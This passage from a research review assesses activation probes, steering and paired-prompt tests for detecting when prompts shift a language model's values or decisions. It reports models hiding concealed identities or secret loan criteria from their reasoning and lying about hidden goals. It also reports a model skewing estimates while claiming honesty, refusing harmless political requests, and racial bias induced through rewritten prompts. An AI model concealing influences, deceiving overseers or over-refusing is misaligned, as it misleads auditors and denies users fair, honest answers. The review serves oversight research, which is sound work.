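The steering strength should also stay within the range that prompts produce. If the most partisan system prompts move the projection score by 2, and an answer changes when steering moves it by 10, the change occurs in a state that no prompt has been shown to cause.

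### Refusals and traits that don't move

Steering can affect different models differently. *Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 2 9B on 126 political statements. In the paper, a model counts as ideologically deep if it can adopt political roles without refusing and has many political features. When Gemma was steered towards conservative answers, its answers shifted steadily in that direction and it never refused. Llama mostly responded by refusing more often, with an average refusal rate of 5.5–10.5%, depending on the steering method and on whether the prompt included an argument.

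Each statement activated about 7.3 times as many sparse autoencoder features in Gemma as in Llama. Removing a small set of political features from Gemma made it refuse more often. Kabir and colleagues conclude that a model may refuse harmless political requests because it lacks the features to answer them, not because of a safety rule.

The removal experiment is stronger evidence for this than the feature count. The figure of 7.3 covers every feature active on a statement, political or not. It also comes from comparing autoencoders from two separate projects, and the number of active features depends partly on how an autoencoder was trained. The autoencoder for Llama also came from the base model.

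The multilingual experiment also weakens the explanation, because it moved the same version of Llama to the right in English without a single unusable answer. Llama evidently can give conservative answers, at least on that questionnaire and with that steering method. A rise in a detector's score could therefore predict changed answers in one setting and refusals in another.

In July 2026, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied steering to 53 traits, such as empathy, sarcasm and curiosity. None was a political position. A language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the trait, from 0 to 100, with and without steering:

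| Label | Criterion | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | At least 70 without steering, rises by 10 or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 without steering, rises by 10 or more | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 and hardly rises, or no usable vector | 1 | 6 |

Moving the cutoff for the rise to 5 or 15 changed at most ten labels per model, so the counts are approximate. An intractable trait may still be present in the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed for an "evil" vector, so Zeng and colleagues took one from a version of the model with weaker safeguards. Adding that vector to the original model raised its evil score to 61.6.

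The natural traits are a more serious problem for detection. They start high and have little room to rise, so adding the direction is a weak test of whether the model uses it. "Ethical" was a natural trait in both models, and a detector would need to pick up its loss. Testing whether the model uses the direction requires subtracting it, which Zeng and colleagues didn't do systematically. They also didn't use random vectors for comparison.

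They steered Qwen on two traits at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, all made up of two steerable traits, each trait weakened the other by more than 20 points. Reading two scores separately may therefore poorly predict what a model does when a prompt moves both.

### Cancelling what a prompt did

To connect steering with detection, an experiment would have to begin with a prompt that changes both the answers and the score. The researcher would then return the score to its baseline value and see whether the original answers came back:

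h′ = h_new − [(h_new − h_base)·ŵ] ŵ

The formula resets the activation along the unit-length direction ŵ to its value under the baseline prompt and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Suppose a new prompt raises the probability that a model supports a tax cut from 40% to 60%, and the reset lowers it to 45%. The reset has undone 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the shift. Resetting random directions should undo almost nothing, and adding the same change along ŵ under the baseline prompt should reproduce much of the shift. The reset may have to cover several layers and tokens, because the prompt's influence can re-enter later layers from earlier tokens.

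A detector could work without passing this test if its score were a reliable by-product of the shift, but a different prompt might then change the answers without changing the score. The preference direction in Gemma might well fail the test, since removing it left nearly all of the model's choices unchanged.

Sauter and Schirmer's experiment comes closest to this test for moral judgments. They gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option broke a moral rule, then added context that favoured breaking it. They spelled out the benefits, described suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative. Most of these changes made the models 5–15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

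In Llama 3.1 8B, they computed the average difference between activations with and without the context, giving more weight to dilemmas where the context had changed the answer more. They then subtracted this vector at different strengths while the model answered 32 new dilemmas with the context included. Subtracting it strongly enough reduced the average shift to zero and then reversed it, but lowered scores on tests of other abilities by 1–3 points.

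A strength of −1 removes the average movement once, which should be about enough if the context works through this direction. The lines that Sauter and Schirmer fitted to their results give these figures:

| Added context | Average shift | Undone at strength −1 | Strength needed to reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 8.9 points | 2.2 points (25%) | −4.0 |
| Suffering | 2.4 points | 2.6 points (108%) | −0.9 |
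| Relationship | 5.8 points | 1.7 points (29%) | −3.4 |

The result for suffering is what one would expect if the effect came through the direction. For the other two, removing the average movement undid less than a third of the shift, so the larger subtractions probably compensated for influences outside that direction. The movements also differed a lot between dilemmas. In the question format used to compute the vectors, the average cosine between two dilemmas' movements was only 0.13–0.20. If all the movements were equally long, their common direction would account for about 13–20% of a typical movement's squared length.

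The vectors also changed the answers to dilemmas that had no added context, by 2.0–2.8 points per unit of strength. They seem to push the model generally towards or away from breaking rules, which could offset a prompt's effect even if the prompt acted along a different direction. An average shift of zero also doesn't mean that the original answers returned, since some dilemmas could end up above their baseline and others below it.

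Subtracting the vector at every token worked much better than subtracting it only at the last token of the prompt. Much of the context's influence may therefore still be at earlier tokens at that layer, where a probe that reads only the last token would miss it.

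## Changed decisions behind acceptable answers

A detector that reads activations would be most useful where a prompt changes the model's decisions but the text gives no sign of it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a similar case in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo a political identity and had it agree or disagree with propositions from the Political Compass Test. Some prompts just told the model to answer as, for example, a Democrat. Others also told it never to mention this and to make its reasoning appear neutral. Another language model then checked whether the written reasoning cited the identity.

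| Identity | Rise in agreement, open | Reasoning cites identity | Rise in agreement, concealed | Reasoning cites identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 6.5 points | 67% | 14.5 points | 0% |
| Radical Democrat | 11.3 points | 89% | 12.9 points | 0% |
| Republican | 19.4 points | 18% | 23.4 points | 0% |
| Radical Republican | 32.3 points | 48% | 38.7 points | 0% |

The rises are relative to the same model without an identity. Under concealment, all but the Radical Democrat result were statistically significant after correction for seven comparisons.

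The experiment was small, though. The test has 62 propositions, and the Democrat result (14.5 points, p = 0.004) is consistent with nine answers changing from "disagree" to "agree" and none changing back. The Radical Democrat result (12.9 points, p = 0.008) is consistent with eight changing to "agree" and none changing back, which is one proposition short of significance. The effects were larger with concealment than without it, but only by about one to five propositions per identity.

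The effects also don't show a move to the left or the right. Every identity raised agreement, but agreeing is the left-wing answer on some propositions and the right-wing answer on others. Debevc and colleagues count nine of each among the 18 economic propositions. A model that took on a Democrat's views should therefore have changed some answers to "disagree". Perhaps the identities mainly made the model more likely to agree, as joy may have done in the German questionnaire experiment. Arcuschin and colleagues take the larger Republican effects as indirect support for a Democratic default, but they would need to score each answer as left or right to show this.

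The experiment shows that a concealed instruction can change a model's answers without being mentioned in its reasoning. The check covered only mentions of the identity, so a grader looking for slanted arguments might still have caught some of these answers.

### Comparing paired prompts

Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect with a paired-prompt test, which changes one element of a prompt and compares the decisions. Only pairs with different decisions count. If *b* pairs get a "yes" only in one version and *c* pairs only in the other, McNemar's test computes

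χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the changed element has no effect, flips should be about equally common in both directions. With 60 flips one way and 20 the other, χ² is 20, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large in about one of every 100,000 tests.

This method compares the model's decisions, so it needs neither activations nor the model's explanation. When two loan applications differ only in the applicant's ethnicity and one group gets more approvals, ethnicity must have affected the decisions, whatever reasons the model gave. In one pair, the applicant was a janitor with an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him when the application called him Caucasian, saying the income seemed implausible for a janitor and might indicate fraud. When the application called him African American, the model described the same income as strong and approved the loan. Either answer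 could pass as careful underwriting. Over 1,490 pairs, specifying a minority ethnicity raised the approval rate by 6 percentage points, and the model cited ethnicity in its reasoning in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision flipped.

The researchers automated the search for such effects. One language model suggests what might influence a decision, another writes the paired versions, and a third checks whether the reasoning cites the changed element. Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), they found 52 uncited effects of 1.5 to 6 points. Most were effects of gender or ethnicity, but tone also had an uncited effect on two Gemma models, which approved more loans when the application was formal. Writing style can mislead a partisan probe, but here it changed the decisions themselves, so a detector's designer can't assume that a change of style is harmless.

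They also tested the method on hidden instructions. They gave Gemma 3 27B a system prompt with a secret criterion for approving loans, such as the applicant's gender, and told it to keep the criterion out of its reasoning. The method found 34 of 40 such biases and always got the direction right. In the six misses, the decisions had changed significantly, but the checker wrongly marked the reasoning as citing the criterion. But the criteria came from the list the method had already generated for this task, so the 85% detection rate doesn't show how often the method would generate the right criterion to test.

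This version of the test works without a baseline prompt because it changes the case and keeps the suspicious system prompt. For example, an auditor could change an applicant's political background to look for a concealed political identity. Pairing also reduces the number of decisions needed. If a fifth of pairs flip, about 630 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point difference, while unpaired cases require roughly 1,600 decisions under each prompt.

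Much newer models also give answers that hide the influence of values. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version, the user promised a donation to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and in the other, if it did not. In one run where an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its estimate to 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was being honest. Qwen and Gemini models more often admitted that they were aiming for an estimate that would help the good cause.

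Nobody knows the true number of spots, so no single estimate looks wrong. Betley and colleagues point out that this kind of bias can't be measured from one run. For the same reason, it is hard to remove by training on single answers.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* uses paired requests for political writing, such as asking a model to criticise Islam and then Christianity. A language model judged how evenly each pair of answers treated its subjects. The best of seven leading models scored 47.4% for consistent tone, and GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%. These pairs are less controlled than two job applications that differ in one line, because the two religions differ in more than their political associations, and some differences between the answers may be justified.

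### Political roles in questionnaires and classification tasks

Debevc and colleagues also tested whether political roles affect tasks other than questionnaires. They gave five roles to each of eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, four for the corners of the political compass and one for the centre. Each role came as a short label or a longer description.

The roles had large effects on the bigger models' questionnaire scores. Without a role, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis, which runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right). It scored 6.94 in a laissez-faire role and −7.42 in a Marxist one.

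Not every role shifted answers in the direction its name suggests. In the authoritarian-left role, 74% of economic answers went to the left, but only 48% of social answers went in the authoritarian direction, where random answers would give 50%. These averages leave out the smallest model, which answered almost at random. Refusals were very rare, so they don't explain the result on social questions. Anyone training a probe on role prompts should label the activations by the measured answers, because the role's name may not describe what the model did.

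The centrist role mostly made answers milder. In Gemma 3 27B, the share of economic answers that were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61% to 21%, but the share that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%. A check for extreme opinions would show a large improvement even though most of the left lean remained.

Even a prompt that took no political position could shift the answers. One variant told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When no role was assigned, this variant raised average agreement with a claim of racial superiority by 1.32 steps on a four-point scale. Debevc and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates how large the effect can get rather than its usual size.

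The researchers then gave the models two classification tasks. In the first, the models judged whether 13,320 texts were hate speech against one of ten groups. The average probability of "hate" varied across roles with a standard deviation of at most 0.13, which the researchers consider modest next to the models' uncertainty about individual texts. But this average covers all ten groups, so a rise for one group could have cancelled out a fall for another. The reported results don't rule this out, because they give accuracy for each group only without a role.

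In the second task, the models decided whether the sentiment towards the target of a debate topic was positive or negative. Ideological roles lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points, compared with about 3 points for the centrist role. The task had only 30 topics, so a 10-point drop corresponds to three topics. Each answer was only a label for "positive" or "negative", so an output classifier would have had nothing to flag.

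A role's effect on questionnaire answers therefore poorly predicts its effect on other tasks. Shen and colleagues similarly found that survey answers poorly predicted everyday judgments.

### Equal approvals and an internal difference

Activations can also differ while decisions stay the same. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary paper, reports this in mortgage decisions. It concerns race, not moral or political values.

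Gemma 3 12B evaluated 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically White or typically Black name. It approved 27.27% of the White-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name, a split consistent with chance (p = 0.83).

At the last token of the prompt, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The researchers describe this as the model amplifying racial information and then suppressing it. But most of the growth may not be specific to race, because the activations as a whole must have grown about as fast. The difference was about 1% of the size of the whole activation both at layer 24, where it began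 to grow, and at layer 46, near its peak.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added it to the activations for 32 approved White-named applications. Adding 40 times the average difference at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. But the average difference is about 1% as long as the activation, so the added vector was about 40% as long, far larger than the change a different name produces. The result shows that the model has a latent capacity to decide differently, but not that its ordinary decisions were biased.

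As a placebo test, they repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group, and the vectors were much shorter and flipped far fewer decisions. This makes it unlikely that just any difference between two names would produce the same average difference. The test is weaker evidence about steering, because a shorter vector multiplied by the same number changes the activations less.

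The same problem affects another of the researchers' tests. They multiplied the difference vector from layer 46 by 10 and added it at layer 24, which flipped all 32 approvals. They see this as evidence that the layer 46 vector still carries information relevant to the decision. But that vector is much longer than the one from layer 24, and its length alone could account for the stronger effect.

Steering approved applications with White-associated names towards the average for Black-named applications produced denials, but steering denied Black-named applications towards the White-named average produced hardly any approvals. In Qwen 2.5 14B, steering worked best on Black-named applications instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, it made the output too incoherent for the decisions to be reliable. The size of the internal difference between the groups would not, on its own, have shown which group was at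 risk in each model.

Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for the racial signal in sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma. They ranked the features by how strongly they varied with race after accounting for credit score, income and other details, but none of the top features had a racial meaning. An auditor who inspected only labelled features would therefore have missed a difference that simple averages revealed. The signal may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it.

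The 1,500 pairs mainly illustrate how a detector could raise false alarms. A probe for this difference could tell the two groups apart even though the names had no measurable effect on approvals.

The researchers did produce a real shift with prompts by having another language model rewrite the underwriter's instructions to widen the racial gap without explicitly asking for discrimination. In the most successful of four runs, the underwriter approved 37.6% of White-named and 10.0% of Black-named applicants in 500 new pairs. In the least successful, the figures were 19.6% and 17.8%. The most successful prompt told the underwriter to consider names and regions, so a careful reader would have been suspicious. The paper doesn't report whether the internal difference grew under these prompts, so it doesn't show whether that difference can signal a shift as well as cause one.

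### Probes and paired-prompt tests compared

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run a paired-prompt test, and Arcuschin and colleagues tested closed models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic this way. A probe needs the model's activations, so it works only on open models or with the developer's cooperation.

The search across seven models and three tasks took 3.9 million requests and cost $5,043, or about $97 per effect found. Testing a single suspected effect with 630 pairs would cost about $2 at the study's average price per response, plus the cost of writing the pairs. A probe costs almost nothing to run once built, but building and checking one for stance shifts requires prompts whose effects on decisions are known, and measuring those effects takes paired tests.

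A paired test can detect only the effects of factors that someone thought to vary, and it can give misleading results when the two versions differ in an unintended way. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate elements for such reasons. A probe doesn't need a matched version of each case, but it is limited to the concept it was trained to detect and may respond to wording or topic instead of that concept.

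A probe's main advantage is that it can give a reading during a live conversation. A paired test could also rerun a user's question with one detail changed, but a single flipped answer is weak evidence that the detail mattered. In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, decisions flipped in 5–20% of pairs, but the net effects were only a few points, so an alarm for every flip would mostly detect random variation.

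*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes can also detect a warning sign of hallucinations, or invented facts, before the model writes its first word. Measures of the model's confidence in its output were more accurate than the probes in every model above 410 million parameters, but they require the model to start answering.

Probes in live use also need maintenance. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless model updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while the AUC hardly moved. Remeasuring that rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates, while checking only the AUC missed most of them.

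### The search for a complete test

A complete test would need a prompt that changes the model's values or positions, outputs that pass a text classifier, and a probe with a reported false-alarm rate. No published study appears to combine all three.

The closest study, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), is about lying. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. They then tested the probes on two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having a goal that only one of them had, so one was lying and the other was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts looked alike, and a reader couldn't tell from the text which model was lying. The best probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

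This is strong evidence that activations can reveal something the text doesn't. But the hidden goals came from training, not from a prompt, and the probe is meant to detect statements the model knows are false. A model that favours one party's applicants and gives true but selective reasons may never make such a statement. The probe might still help with concealed instructions. If the system prompt had assigned the model a political identity that influenced its answer, and the model denied this when asked, the denial would be a lie. If the shift were only a side effect of a prompt, the model would have nothing to lie about. Even at these rates, if one prompt in a hundred caused a shift, only about a quarter of the probe's alarms would be correct.

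*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) uses the right kind of prompt but does not probe activations. Models were given system prompts containing biases, for example against Muslims, and wrote stories and code that looked harmless. The screening method tests whether these texts become more probable when the model is first given a biased statement, compared with 20 neutral statements of the same form. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. With only 12 neutral datasets, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%. The method also applies to whole datasets and requires someone to guess the bias in advance.

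*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) set its probes' threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary instructions. The probes are meant to detect false statements by censored Chinese models, not changes in values, and ordinary instructions include few of the political prompts that would test a stance detector.

In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) studied political activations by describing different voters to seven models and measuring how strongly each description activated components linked to particular parties. These measurements sometimes matched real election surveys better than the models' own answers did. However, they estimate how the described person would vote, not the model's own position.

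| Study | Values changed by a prompt | What the text shows | False alarms of an activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Yes, through a concealed identity | Reasoning never cites the identity | No probe |
| *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* | Yes, through a biased system prompt | Harmless-looking stories and code | No probe |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | No, goals came from training | Identical denials | 3% |
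| *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* | No, false statements by censored models | False statements | Threshold set at 1% |
| Gilg and colleagues | Yes, for choices between tasks | Not tested | Not reported |

The missing combination could be studied in an existing model, Gemma 3 27B. Its weights are open, Arcuschin and colleagues gave it secret loan criteria, and Gilg and colleagues had already read its preferences with a probe. The loan experiment recorded only the model's decisions and written reasoning.
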